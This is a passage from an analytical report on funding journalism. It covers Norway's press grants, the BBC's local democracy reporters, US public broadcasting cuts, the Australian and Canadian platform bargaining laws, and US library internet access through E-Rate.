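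The money can also support companies while their staff shrinks. Local papers with a larger rival made a combined surplus of NOK 32 million after support in 2025, up from 19 million, even though their grants fell slightly. Their staff fell from 364 to 329. The category had one paper fewer, but at the average staff size that would account for only seven or eight of the 35 lost positions. No rule requires a paper to spend its grant on journalists, and a paper can publish the minimum of 480 articles with very few journalists.

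### Established papers and the move online

Critics of press subsidies argue that they protect publishers who are already in business. A committee that reviewed Norway's media policy in 2017 credited the grants with a stable press across the country and growth in the number of local papers. It also warned that the ten largest recipients took a large share of the money. In 2025 six national papers still received 38% of it. A new paper must publish for a year and find 700 paying subscribers before it can receive anything. To compensate, Norway pays new recipients an additional grant in their first year. Some new papers do qualify. The category of local papers with a larger rival grew from 34 in 2021 to 46 in 2025, though ten of the additions were existing papers that municipal mergers had put in competition.

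Ownership has still become more concentrated. Amedia, Schibsted and Polaris Media controlled 74.5% of newspaper circulation in 2024, up from 73.1% a year earlier. Medietilsynet has seen no sign that these groups buy papers to close them, and it notes that a small paper may need a large group's technology to move online.

Subsidies could also slow that move by making it easier to keep printing. Norway opened its grants to digital papers only in 2014. Until recently, it paid local papers in the far north double the usual fixed sum only if they appeared in print. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Decision on amendments to Norwegian production grant scheme* (2024) describes the changes that removed this condition. Papers with grants still depend more on print, earning 48% of their revenue from digital products in 2025, compared with about 62% for other papers.

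But papers with grants have been catching up. Between 2021 and 2025 their digital revenue rose by 87%, compared with about 45% at other papers. They started from a lower base, so this does not show that grants speed up the move to digital, but it makes it unlikely that grants stop it. Publishers also have a commercial reason to keep printing. Medietilsynet estimates that 201 papers that publish both in print and online would have earned NOK 1.3 billion less in 2025 without their print editions.

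### Reporters paid by the BBC

Britain's Local Democracy Reporting Service pays for reporters instead of supporting a newspaper's whole budget. The BBC launched it in 2017 and describes it as "a public service news agency" (Public Interest News Foundation, *BBC local news briefing paper*, 2025). Local publishers compete for BBC-funded contracts to employ the reporters. The stories go to every qualifying partner, including outlets that employ no reporters under the scheme.

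The service began with 150 reporters and now pays for 165. If each post costs £40,000 to £50,000, including the employer's costs, the total is £6.6 million to £8.3 million a year. The reporters attend council meetings and cover other public bodies. They revealed a drastic fall in bus journeys across the country and failures in criminal background checks. They also revealed that staff in Gloucestershire had sold part-worn police tyres for their own gain.

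*Four years on, BBC Local News Partnership is a success* reports 200,000 stories in three and a half years, or more than seven a week for each of the 150 reporters. That pace suits reports of meetings better than long investigations. The News Media Association's *Local News Partnership ‘A Great Success’ Which Delivers ‘Real Value’* (2020) gives a much higher figure, 3,200 stories a week, probably because it counts a story each time a partner ran it. *Half a Million Stories* (Gibbins, 2025) puts the total at 500,000 stories by August 2025, available to more than 1,100 titles.

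The evaluations are favourable but provide only weak evidence of the scheme's effect. The News Media Association, which reported the 2020 review's praise, represents publishers who benefit from the scheme. The UK government's *Local news provision and local public service performance* is more independent. Many interviewees called the service crucial for scrutinising councils, and some wanted it to cover more public services. But local officials and some journalists thought that scrutiny had become less intense overall.

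None of this shows how much council reporting there would have been without the BBC's money. Suppose a newsroom with two council reporters wins a contract, hires a third, and moves one of its own to sport. The BBC can count hundreds of extra stories, but two reporters still cover the councils. Researchers could compare the number of council stories before and after 2017 in places with more and fewer funded reporters, but the service went to all parts of the United Kingdom, so there is no group of councils without it to compare against. The strongest available evidence is that the contracts pay for named posts with a defined job, which links money to reporting more closely than Norway's grants do.

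Established publishers have an advantage here too, because a company needs a newsroom and some administrative capacity to bid. The BBC tendered 118 contracts starting in July 2025, and its *New Local Democracy Reporter Scheme contracts announced* (2025) lists only four organisations that had not held one before, including a community radio station in Northampton. Sharing the stories reduces the advantage, though a small outlet that republishes them cannot decide what the reporter covers.

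Council leaders have complained about the coverage. In The MJ's *Local democracy reporters aid transparency*, Martin Tett, the leader of Buckinghamshire's council, accepted that reporters should hold councils to account but questioned their "tone and balance" and asked for more positive stories. Some council press officers agreed with him, while others called the reporting full and fair. Tett could not cut the reporters' pay, but the Aurelia Star in Iowa had no such protection from its county board.

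### American stations without federal money

Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations. The corporation spent most of its money on local stations and much of the rest on the national networks, NPR and PBS. Stations bought programmes from the networks, so federal money also reached NPR indirectly. Less than 2% of NPR's revenue came directly from the government, but federal money made up 8% to 10% of the average public radio station's budget and a larger share of television stations' budgets. Rural stations, which have the fewest donors, depended on it most.

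In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that withdrew federal funding from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which then closed. By the following summer, public stations and networks had laid off more than 500 people, according to *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026), an NPR report that no NPR executive reviewed before publication. NPR still had 242 member stations, two fewer than before.

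| Station | Public money lost | Cuts to staff | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSUT, rural Colorado | 20% of its annual funds | None | Donations, new federal aid for stations serving tribes, philanthropic grants |
| WNIN, Evansville, Indiana | About half its budget, state and federal together | 20% | Donations, philanthropic grants |
| KCRW, Los Angeles | 5% of its budget | 10% | Donations, since falling back |

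The KSUT figure comes from *A year after Trump funding cuts, public media finds support from audiences* (Folkenflik, 2026). At these three stations, the staff cuts did not match the loss of public money. KCRW's president attributed its cuts partly to changes in how Americans follow news and entertainment, which would have happened anyway.

Donations rose, but they replaced only part of the lost money. WNIN lost about $1.5 million. Its members gave a little over $1 million, about 40% more than usual, and the extra gifts, roughly $300,000, covered a fifth of the loss. The station still expected to end the year with a surplus, but only after it had laid off staff, dropped programmes and received money from the Public Media Bridge Fund, a short-term fund set up by philanthropists. Folkenflik (2026) also reported, in a radio version of the story, that WNIN and many other stations expect deficits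 next year.

South Dakota Public Broadcasting laid off seven of its 11 journalists and cancelled *In the Moment*, a weekly public affairs programme. Angry listeners then helped its foundation raise a record $8 million, and the station rehired the programme's host, Lori Walsh, to make a daily podcast and a radio segment without her two producers.

The loss of a public radio station's reporters may leave some American counties with no local journalist. Public radio signals reach most of the country's news deserts, but a signal can come from a studio a hundred miles away. The count of 500 layoffs includes the networks' staff and people who were not journalists, so it cannot show how many reporters were lost in places with no other source of local news.

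Critics of federal funding see the first year without it as proof that it was unnecessary. The Ron Paul Institute's *NPR is Doing Alright Without US Government Funding* (2026) puts NPR's shortfall at $8 million, a little under 3% of its annual budget. The argument is fair for NPR, which has national donors and received one gift of $80 million, but less convincing for rural stations, several of which survived the year on emergency grants. KSUT also received public money again, because Congress restored aid to stations that serve tribal audiences. KCRW's president says donations are already returning to their earlier level.

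No one has yet properly estimated what the federal money had preserved. Researchers could do so with the method of the Craigslist studies, comparing stations that relied heavily on federal money with those that hardly used it, before and after 2025. They would need to allow for the tribal aid and the Bridge Fund, which went to some of the stations most at risk.

### Whether rules can protect the money

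Governments that fund journalism can threaten to withdraw the money. One defence is to fix the rules in advance and let a body outside the government make the decisions. The United States had gone further than most countries in this. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit, stood between politicians and stations, and Congress approved its money two years ahead so that politicians could not use each year's budget as a threat.

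These protections stopped the president but not Congress. In spring 2025 Trump tried to cut off NPR and PBS by executive order. NPR, KSUT and other stations sued, and in March 2026 they won. By then Congress had withdrawn the money by an ordinary law, and the court's ruling did not restore it. Advance approval did not protect the funding either, because Congress could cancel money it had already approved.

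State governments influenced what stations kept. To hold on to its state funding, South Dakota Public Broadcasting had promised to keep broadcasting the legislature's full sessions and every high-school varsity game. By Folkenflik's account, this left it little choice but to cut the newsroom, so it has fewer journalists to question the legislators it broadcasts. In Indiana, the host of a public affairs programme on WNIN asked Governor Mike Braun whether the state might restore its funding, and acknowledged that he was asking on behalf of the station's chief executive. Braun sounded open to it. Asking a governor for money in an interview makes it awkward for a station to question him about anything else.

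Norway's formula gives individual papers better protection. A minister who dislikes an article cannot cancel the newspaper's grant, because Medietilsynet calculates it and the company can appeal. In January the appeals board, Medieklagenemnda (2026), considered a dispute about Altinget, a publisher of political news. Medietilsynet had refused Altinget a grant because it put out six niche publications, and the rules allow a recipient company to publish only one. The dispute was over that rule rather than Altinget's journalism. The board heard eleven complaints about grants in 2024 and upheld none, according to Medietilsynet's *Årsrapport 2024* (2025). That may mean that the regulator applies the rules well, or that the board rarely overrules it.

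The formula leaves politicians with more power over groups of papers than over individual ones. The ministry chooses how much each category receives, which the EFTA Surveillance Authority calls "ultimately a political decision". Only six papers are in the category for national papers with a larger rival, so cutting that category's funding would come close to a decision about particular newspapers. A reclassification in 2023 moved the weekly Morgenbladet into this category and doubled its grant.

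Norwegian governments have also let the grants lose value without openly attacking the press. Mediebedriftene (2026), the publishers' association, calculates that the NOK 424 million paid out in 2024 was worth no more than the 1994 total after inflation, although about 45% more papers shared it. On those figures, the average grant has fallen by about 31% in real terms. Norway now sets its media budgets in four-year frameworks to make them more predictable. In its submission *Innspill til fireårige styringssignaler i perioden 2027–2030* (2026), the journalists' union Norsk Journalistlag asks for at least NOK 150 million more a year and for the framework to be a minimum, not a limit. Publishers and journalists have an interest in saying support is too low, but a fixed sum does lose value when prices rise.

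Norsk Redaktørforening, the editors' association, would like the grants to work more like the tax exemption, with every paper that meets the conditions entitled to support and no fixed total to divide. The ministry could then no longer move money between categories. A tax exemption is hard to use against one newspaper, but a majority in parliament can change it for all of them in a single budget. Politicians reversed part of the exemption in the 2023 budget, and Medietilsynet has since asked for equal treatment of written, audio and video news.

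British reporters are well protected from the councils they cover because the BBC pays them and private editors direct their work. They have less protection from national politics. The BBC funds the service as a commitment under its Royal Charter, which sets out the BBC's duties and expires at the end of 2027. The reporters' current contracts, which run for two and a half years from July 2025, end at the same time. The government's 2025 Green Paper on the BBC's future strongly commits to the service, according to the Public Interest News Foundation's *PINF welcomes local news partnership presented by BBC Green Paper* (2025), but the 165 posts depend on what the next Charter and the BBC's next budget provide.

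## Making platforms pay for news in Australia and Canada

The public pays for the Norwegian and British schemes through taxes and the television licence, but Australia and Canada tried to make technology companies pay for journalism. Both passed a bargaining code, a law that pushes digital platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers, aimed at Google and at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Australia's 2021 code brought publishers a reported A$250 million a year until Meta stopped paying. Canada's 2023 law brought C$100 million a year from Google, but Meta responded by removing news from its Canadian services. In August 2026 Australia passed a second law, which imposes a levy on large platforms whether or not they carry news.

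### How the Australian code works

Australia's competition regulator concluded in 2019 that publishers could not do without Google and Facebook. If one newspaper withdrew from Google's search results, its readers would find the story on a rival's site, and Google would lose almost nothing. The government first asked the platforms to agree to a voluntary code. When that failed, parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021.

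As a first step, the treasurer may designate a platform that has a large bargaining advantage over Australian publishers, which makes the rest of the code binding on it. Before deciding, the treasurer must consider whether the company already supports journalism through its own deals.

A designated platform must negotiate in good faith with any registered news business that asks. Registration involves content, Australian audience and professional standards tests, according to *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm JWS. The platform must not drop a publisher's stories because the publisher asked for money.

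If negotiation and mediation both fail, the dispute goes to final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one sum, and a panel must choose one of the two unless both would seriously harm the public interest, in which case it can amend an offer. The panel considers what the news is worth to the platform, what the platform's audience is worth to the publisher, and what the news costs to produce.

In a hypothetical dispute, a publisher asks for A$60 million, the platform offers A$12 million, and the panel thinks A$20 million would be fair. An ordinary arbitrator might split the difference and award A$36 million, which rewards the publisher for asking too much. A final-offer panel has to pick whichever proposal is closer to A$20 million, so the publisher gets A$12 million. Had the publisher asked for A$25 million, it would have won. Each side therefore does best to propose a sum it thinks the panel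 will find reasonable, and if the two sums are close, they may as well settle.

### The deals and Meta's exit

The threat of designation and arbitration was enough to produce deals, though no treasurer has designated a platform and no panel has heard a case. Google, which had warned that it might withdraw its search engine from Australia, began signing agreements just before the law passed. Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week in February 2021, then restored it after the government agreed to amendments, including one requiring the treasurer to consider a company's existing deals before designating it.

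The two companies signed more than 30 agreements, reportedly worth about A$250 million a year, and Google accounted for around 70% of them. These figures come from a speech by an opposition senator whose party wrote the code (Henderson, 2026, *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*). The contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the total or find out how much of it paid for reporting.

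The code let the platforms choose whom to pay. The large commercial groups News Corp, Nine and Seven West Media signed with both companies, and so did the ABC, the main public broadcaster, which used the money to hire reporters in regional Australia. Facebook refused to deal with SBS, the other public broadcaster, and with The Conversation, a site where academics write about the news, although Google had signed with both. The government could have designated Facebook over these refusals but did not.

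In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. Henderson calls this a breach of the law, but the code's duties bind only designated platforms, and Meta was not one. Designating it then might have achieved little, because a platform that carries no news has nothing to bargain over, and Meta had already shown in Canada that it was willing to remove news for good. Rod Sims, who had run the competition regulator when it designed the code, suggested an amendment that would treat a large platform as carrying news whether it did or not, but the government chose a levy instead.

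### The 2026 levy

The News Bargaining Incentive became law in August 2026. It covers social media services with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia, and search engines with more than 10 million, if their owner earns over A$250 million a year from advertising on them in Australia. SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms* (2026), a Reuters report, names Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn. It gives the rate as 2.5%, as did most reports that day, but a last-minute amendment had raised it to 2.75%.

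According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), the charge is 2.75% of the platform's Australian advertising revenue from two years earlier, and the platform can reduce it by paying news publishers. Each A$1 paid to a large publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each A$1 paid to a small or medium publisher reduces it by A$2. To get any reduction, the platform must make deals with at least eight news groups. Payments to any one group can reduce the charge by at most 25%, calculated at the A$1.50 and A$2 rates.

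Take a platform with A$2.4 billion of advertising revenue. Its charge is 2.75% of that, or A$66 million, so each news group can remove at most A$16.5 million. A payment of A$11 million to a large publisher reaches that limit. The platform could clear its bill with three large publishers and five small ones:

| Deals | Platform pays | Offset rate | Taken off the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large publishers, A$11 million each | A$33 million | 150% | A$49.5 million |
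| Five small publishers, A$1.65 million each | A$8.25 million | 200% | A$16.5 million |
| Total | A$41.25 million | | A$66 million |

Making the deals costs this platform A$41.25 million, compared with A$66 million for refusing. The difference is larger after tax if the platform can deduct its payments to publishers as a business expense, because the tax office's guidance, *News bargaining incentive*, rules out deducting the charge. If the platform stopped at seven deals, it would owe the whole A$66 million on top of what it had paid the seven publishers, and it could not carry those payments forward to another year.

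The eight-deal rule does not guarantee eight substantial deals. KPMG and JWS mention no minimum size, so the platform in the example could pay four large publishers A$11 million each, enough to cancel its bill, and sign four others for very little. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that two or three large publishers could each still take a quarter of a platform's payments. The government had cut that limit on each publisher's share to about 17% in early August. AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reports that Nine and News Corp objected that the cut undervalued the companies with the most journalists, and that the government restored the 25% limit.

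If platforms pay the charge, the government passes the money on to newsrooms. A tenth goes to grants, split equally between the national newswire, Australian Associated Press, and small publishers. The rest goes to news businesses according to how many editorial staff they employ, with extra weight for small, regional and minority-community publishers. If the platform in the example paid all A$66 million and newsrooms claimed for 4,000 journalists, they would receive about A$14,850 per journalist before weighting. A local paper with four reporters would get around A$59,000 without having to negotiate with Google.

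According to Henderson, the Treasury expected the 2.5% rate to bring publishers A$200 million to A$250 million a year. At 2.75%, the same estimate would rise to A$220 million to A$275 million. The 2021 deals were reportedly worth A$250 million, and Australian prices have risen by about a fifth since then, so the levy probably will not bring publishers as much as those deals did after inflation.

Publishers disagreed about whether the offsets would produce deals. The Public Interest Journalism Initiative (PIJI) reported that Scott Purcell, co-founder of the online magazine Man of Many, doubted that any platform would trade "a global precedent for a discount here". A platform that fears other countries will copy the law may choose to pay a tax under protest rather than sign contracts conceding that it should pay for news. No results are available yet to test this.

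The levy covers search engines that use a language model to summarise their results, but not AI services that answer questions without running a web search. When a reader switches from Google to a stand-alone chatbot, the law therefore no longer covers that reader's use or the advertising revenue it would have generated.

### Meta's block on news in Canada

Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023 and took effect that December, according to Media in Canada's *CRTC issues first decision under the Online News Act*. It uses the Australian sequence of bargaining, mediation and final-offer arbitration, but it applies automatically to platforms above a certain size that make news available, without a minister having to designate them. Linking to a story counts as making it available. A platform can avoid compulsory bargaining only if the CRTC, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator,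 accepts that it already pays a fair range of news businesses.

Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada on 1 August 2023. Canadian news organisations can no longer post there, and users cannot share links to news. Meta maintains that a platform without news owes nothing under the Act.

*Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024), from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university research group, used a survey and data on news organisations' social media posts to measure what happened after the block. Outlets lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, and 43% across all social media. If engagement elsewhere stayed flat, Meta's services had supplied about half of the total. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 stopped posting altogether. Only 22% of Canadians knew about the block.

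The group's second study, *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026), tracked almost 9 million posts by 856 news organisations on six platforms from January 2023 to December 2025, and surveyed 1,518 people. Between the six months before the block and the six months after, engagement fell by 48% for outlets in large cities and by 89% for those in rural areas and in mid-sized cities. Small outlets had fewer other platforms to turn to. By 2025 fewer than 5% of rural outlets were active on YouTube, and 27% were active on X (formerly Twitter), half the share of two years earlier.

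Some of the decline had other causes. Posting on X fell by 55% over the three years, though X never blocked news in Canada. Three owners of local papers were also in financial trouble around then. Postmedia restructured its debts, SaltWire sought protection from its creditors, and Black Press changed hands. Any paper that closed would have stopped posting even without Meta's block. Neither study has a comparison group, because the block covered the whole country on one day. The 85% fall on Meta's own platforms is hard to explain without the block, but the 212 silent outlets are weaker evidence of its effect.

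It is also unclear whether readers found the news elsewhere. Parker and colleagues estimated that Canadians saw 11 million fewer pieces of news content a day and found no sign that they had made up the difference. In the 2026 survey, 45% of Facebook and Instagram users who knew of the block said they had started visiting news websites directly, and 5% said they had given up on news. But only 41% of Facebook users knew of the block, so the new visitors amount to fewer than one in five Facebook users, probably those who already cared most about news.

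Canadians kept using Facebook to follow politics, and political influencers have filled some of the space left by news organisations. Lavigne and colleagues used language models to classify 160,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2025 about politics and current affairs. Political influencers gave no source for their claims in 76% of cases, compared with 31% for news organisations.

### Google's payments and the auditor's report

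Google had also threatened to remove Canadian news, but in November 2023 it agreed with the government to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. In return, the CRTC exempted it from the Act for five years. The 2026 payment of C$102.5 million is about C$2.50 per Canadian, close in value to what American taxpayers used to spend per person on public broadcasting.

The Canadian Journalism Collective, a non-profit founded by a group of news organisations, divides the money according to how many journalists each applicant employs. In the first year it paid more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The four largest recipients named for 2026 were the newspaper chain Postmedia (C$10.3 million), the broadcasters Bell Media (C$8.6 million) and Corus (C$7 million), and the Globe and Mail (C$4.1 million). Together they received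 about 29% of Google's payment.

An independent auditor's report, which the CRTC published in October 2026, found that some publishers had received too much. Legree (2026), in *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act*, traces the overpayments to March 2025, when the Collective paid out about C$60 million, 60% of the first year's money, before checking applicants' claims about how many journalists they had. Some applicants had overstated their staff or could not document them, and some had counted freelancers, whom the rules exclude. The Collective has been recovering the excess and writing off what it cannot recover. The article discloses that Legree's employer receives money from the Collective.

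The Collective defends the decision. It had checked that each applicant was an eligible news business, and it held back the other 40% until an accounting firm had examined the claims, so that it could deduct overpayments. Gabriel van Loon, a board member, said that less than 0.1% of the first year's money, under C$100,000, could not be recovered. The auditor did not publish the sums recovered or written off, so outsiders cannot confirm his figure. If it is right, paying early lost very little money and got funds months sooner to newsrooms that needed them. The Collective now checks claims before paying.

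The auditor's report does not settle whether publishers as a group came out ahead. Some recipients told the auditor they "made more money before the removal of news on some social media platforms". Losing 11 million views a day is about 4 billion a year, so the loss would cancel Google's C$100 million only if each view had been worth roughly 2.5 cents to publishers. That seems high, since few people click on a headline in a feed. But Google's money is divided according to the number of journalists, so a small-town outlet with two reporters that lost a large Facebook audience could easily be worse off, even if the industry gained.

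### The 2026 budget and the reports that the Act may go

While the Act was still in force, the Canadian government put much larger sums of public money into news and culture. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, counts about C$1.5 billion of new or renewed support in the 2026 budget. Roughly C$500 million of that is for the journalism tax credit, which dates from 2019. Since 2023 the credit has covered 35% of a journalist's pay up to C$85,000, so a reporter on C$60,000 costs the publisher C$39,000 after the refund. Only publishers of written news could claim it before the budget, which extends it to broadcasters such as Bell, Rogers, Corus and Quebecor.

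The budget also permanently doubles the Local Journalism Initiative, which pays for reporters in places with little news coverage and lets other outlets republish their stories, much like the BBC's scheme. The Initiative is far smaller than the tax credit, most of which will go to large newsrooms because anyone who employs eligible journalists can claim it. Both leave news organisations relying on the government they report on, and the credit gives employers a reason to overstate their staff, as the auditor found in claims on Google's money.

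Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has opposed the Online News Act since it was a bill. He argues that it failed in ways the government could have foreseen, with Meta dropping news and Google paying a fixed sum, and that the budget confirms the government has abandoned it. The culture minister, Marc Miller, said in November that the Act and a similar one on streaming services "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would".

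Politico then reported, relying on one anonymous official, that Ottawa was close to a deal with Meta. Under the rumoured terms, described in MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), Meta would allow news again and receive an exemption without paying for links. It would also begin seeking licences to use some Canadian publishers' articles in its AI products. Meta has linked the deal to Canada's trade talks with the United States. Paul Deegan, who heads the publishers' association News Media Canada, does not believe the report. *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift* (Legree, 2026) reports that he had said in August, after meeting Miller's office, that there was "zero evidence" of a shift.

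Defenders of the Act point out that it still produces more than C$100 million a year for several hundred newsrooms at no cost to taxpayers, under an agreement that runs until 2029 with Google, which had paid far less before. They blame Meta for the block and say Meta doesn't enforce it consistently. Parker and colleagues found that 36% of Canadian users still came across news on Meta's platforms, often as screenshots, and said this arguably brings Meta under the Act. MediaPolicy.ca adds that Meta lets some minor outlets post stories from the Canadian Press news agency every day. By 21 November, the CRTC had had a complaint about Meta's conduct for 290 days without ruling on it. Parliament's heritage committee has recommended that Canada keep the Act in trade negotiations and consider updating it to cover AI.

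Geist is right that the Act failed with Meta. The Google money is harder to call a failure, since repealing the Act would presumably end it, and the new tax credits could have supplemented it.

### Why Australia and Canada got different results

The laws differed most in what a platform could do to avoid paying.

| | Australian code, 2021 | Canadian Act, 2023 | Australian levy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
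| Platforms covered | Any the treasurer designates; none so far | Large platforms that carry news | Large platforms, with or without news |
| Payment owed after removing all news | None | None | The full charge, unless the platform makes deals |
| Other way out | Private deals with publishers of the platform's choice | An exemption that the regulator approves | None, but eight or more deals lower the cost |
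| Who divides the money | The platforms | A non-profit, by number of journalists | The platforms, or a formula if they pay the charge |

Google depends on news more than Meta does. People use Google to look things up, so it would be less useful without newspaper articles and might lose users to a competitor. Facebook can fill a feed with posts from friends, groups and influencers. Meta had been showing its users less news for years, and removing the rest did not drive Canadians away. Google therefore paid in both countries, while Meta could drop news.

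But Meta also signed deals in Australia in 2021. One reason may be that the Australian code let it avoid designation by settling privately with publishers it chose, at prices it negotiated, whereas the Canadian Act covered it automatically and asked for deals with a broad range of outlets. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta dropped its Australian deals in 2024 while the code was unchanged. By then it had seen that blocking news in Canada did it little harm.

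The size of the threat also mattered. Under the Australian code, a company that lost in arbitration faced an award with no upper limit, and one that refused to bargain faced heavy fines, so a confidential deal could look cheap. Canadian officials published estimates of what the companies would pay, about C$172 million a year for Google and C$62 million for Meta, while they were still drafting the regulations. Google settled for 58% of the estimate. Meta had to choose between paying C$62 million a year, with the risk that other countries would copy the law, and removing news from its feed.

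Both of the earlier laws tied the obligation to carrying news, so either company could end it by not carrying any. The 2026 levy removes that option, which the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* describes as fixing a loophole. The platform in the example above would save nothing by blocking news. To escape a bill of A$41 million to A$66 million, it would have to give up A$2.4 billion of Australian advertising. It could also reduce the bill without carrying news, because payments that support a publisher's journalism count even if none of the stories appear on the platform.

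The pressure on governments now comes through trade. Platforms that cannot leave Australia can still ask their own government to press it to drop the levy. The White House called an early draft of the levy "foreign extortion", according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, argues in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) that the levy breaks the Australia–United States free trade agreement, because platforms can lower it only by buying from Australian news businesses. The association wants Washington to prepare trade measures in response. If Canada does give up its claim on Meta in its trade talks, it will have done so under this kind of pressure.

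### Whether platforms owe anything for links

The dispute over enforcement stems from a disagreement about who benefits from a link. Critics of both codes say the publisher does, because a link brings it readers at no charge. Publishers post their own stories on Facebook because they want the visits. Meta estimated in 2022 that Facebook's feed had sent Canadian publishers 1.9 billion clicks in a year, worth C$230 million. On this view, if anyone should pay, it is the publishers. Geist describes the Act as making companies pay "for linking to the news", which critics see as a threat to the open web, because anyone can normally link to anything for free.

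Supporters answer that platforms sell advertising to an audience that news helps to attract. Many people read the headline and the line or two beneath it and never click, so the platform gets their attention and the publisher gets nothing. Supporters also say that a free market cannot settle the price when one company controls most searches. MediaPolicy.ca calls this monopoly the best argument for the Canadian Act.

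The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose, to take an invented example, that 1,000 searches for a local story bring Google C$10 of advertising, and would bring only C$8 if its results contained no news. Of those 1,000 people, 300 click through to one publisher, which earns C$12 from them. If only that publisher withdraws, it loses C$12, while Google shows a rival's story and loses nothing. If every publisher withdraws, Google loses C$2, so news as a whole is worth something to Google even though one publisher's link is worth nothing.

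In the example, publishers gain more from the links than Google does, so a payment based only on who benefits more would go to Google. But a publisher bargaining alone will get nothing, even if the industry as a whole contributes something. The codes were meant to solve this by letting publishers bargain together and by bringing in an arbitrator. An arbitrator applying the Australian criteria would have had to estimate all of these numbers, but no case has reached that stage, so nobody knows what price the law would have set. The sums that Google and Meta agreed to pay reflect what they would give to avoid arbitration.

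When Meta blocked news in Canada, publishers lost most of their engagement on its platforms, but Canadians went on using Facebook. This evidence favors the critics' argument about links on social media, at least for stories people used to come across in their feeds. Search has had no comparable test in either country, because Google never carried out its threats.

The levy mostly avoids the question. Daniel Mulino, Australia's assistant treasurer, still defends it as compensation for the use of news, which a transcript from Treasury Ministers (2026) gives as the reason for charging only advertising revenue. But TikTok and LinkedIn pay the same rate as Google, however little news they show, so the CCIA is right that the charge has no real connection with news. The levy is easier to defend as a tax on a profitable industry to pay for something the public needs, which Norway funds through general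 taxation. It is an odd tax, though, because the companies that owe it can decide which newsrooms get most of the money.

The argument over links is also becoming somewhat less important, because Google increasingly answers searches with AI. Canada's agreement with Google expires in 2029, and MediaPolicy.ca expects the company to argue by then that a law about links no longer describes what its search engine does.

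## Public libraries and internet access

When the internet arrived, American public libraries got most of their income from local taxes, which residents paid whether or not they visited. Libraries had no advertising to lose, but they lent books and answered questions, and the web offered answers at home at any hour. If residents stopped needing libraries, councils would eventually question library funding.

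That argument assumed that people had the web at home. In the mid-1990s most did not, including many who already relied on libraries. Libraries had buildings in most towns, staff who were used to helping strangers find things, and a tradition of free use. They became a place to get online, and for about 15 years the internet brought them more visitors.

### How libraries got online

*Public Libraries and the Internet*, by Bertot, Jaeger and colleagues, uses 13 national surveys to trace the growth of internet access in public libraries. In 1994 about 21% of library systems had an internet connection, and by 2002 nearly all did. The average library had two public computers in 1996 and 16 in 2011. By then almost 65% of libraries reported that nobody else in their community offered free computers and internet access.

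Local taxes paid for library buildings and staff, and still do. In Georgia, local governments provided 79.4% of public library funding in 2023, the state 17.6% and the federal government 3%, according to Georgia Public Library Service's *Quick Look* (2024). The local share nationwide was about the same in 1995.

Many of the computers came from the Gates Foundation, the charity of Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. With its partners, it installed more than 47,000 in nearly 11,000 libraries between 1998 and early 2005, according to the Gates Foundation's *Foundation and Libraries Help Ensure All Have Access to Computers* (2005). It committed $250 million, roughly $5,300 per computer, which also covered networking, training and technical support. But computers wear out, and a private donor may not pay to replace them. In 2014 the foundation decided to close its library programme over the next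 three to five years, according to the library news site infoDOCKET (2014).

### How an E-Rate discount works

Libraries needed a more permanent source of money for their monthly internet bills. Congress provided one in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and the Federal Communications Commission set up the program, known as E-Rate, the following year. It gives schools and libraries 20% to 90% off internet service and the equipment that carries it around the building. Telephone companies fund it by paying a required percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls into the Universal Service Fund.

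The discount depends on local poverty and on whether the library is urban or rural. A library first finds the share of pupils in the public school district around its main branch who qualify for the national school lunch programme, which serves low-income families. It then looks up the discount for that share in a table, the *Discount Matrix* (2024). USAC, the company that administers the fund, explains these steps in *Calculating Discounts*.

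Suppose a rural library is in a district where 420 of 1,000 pupils, or 42%, qualify. The library gets a 70% discount, so if its internet service costs $12,000 a year, the fund pays $8,400 and the library pays $3,600. A city library with the same figures would get a 60% discount and pay $4,800. Every branch gets the main branch's discount, so a library system cannot claim more for a branch in its poorest neighbourhood.

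About 73% of public libraries receive E-Rate discounts, according to *30 Years of E-Rate* (2026) in *American Libraries*, the magazine of the American Library Association (ALA). Schools get most of the money. In Ohio, public libraries received $5 million of the state's $73.7 million in 2024, according to *FCC and Affordable Internet for Public Libraries*, from the state's library network, OPLIN. E-Rate and the Gates grants arrived at about the same time and reached libraries nationwide, so the rise in connections cannot show how much either contributed.

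In June 2026 the FCC opened a review of whether to narrow or end E-Rate, since virtually all schools report having broadband (Congressional Research Service, *The Universal Service Fund's E-Rate Program*, 2026). It is also considering stricter rules on children's screen time and on the web filters that libraries must already install to receive the money. Joey Wender, who directs a coalition of schools, libraries and health providers, replies in *A New Threat to E-Rate* (2026) that networks need funding every year, and that ending E-Rate now would be like giving up road maintenance because the highway already exists.

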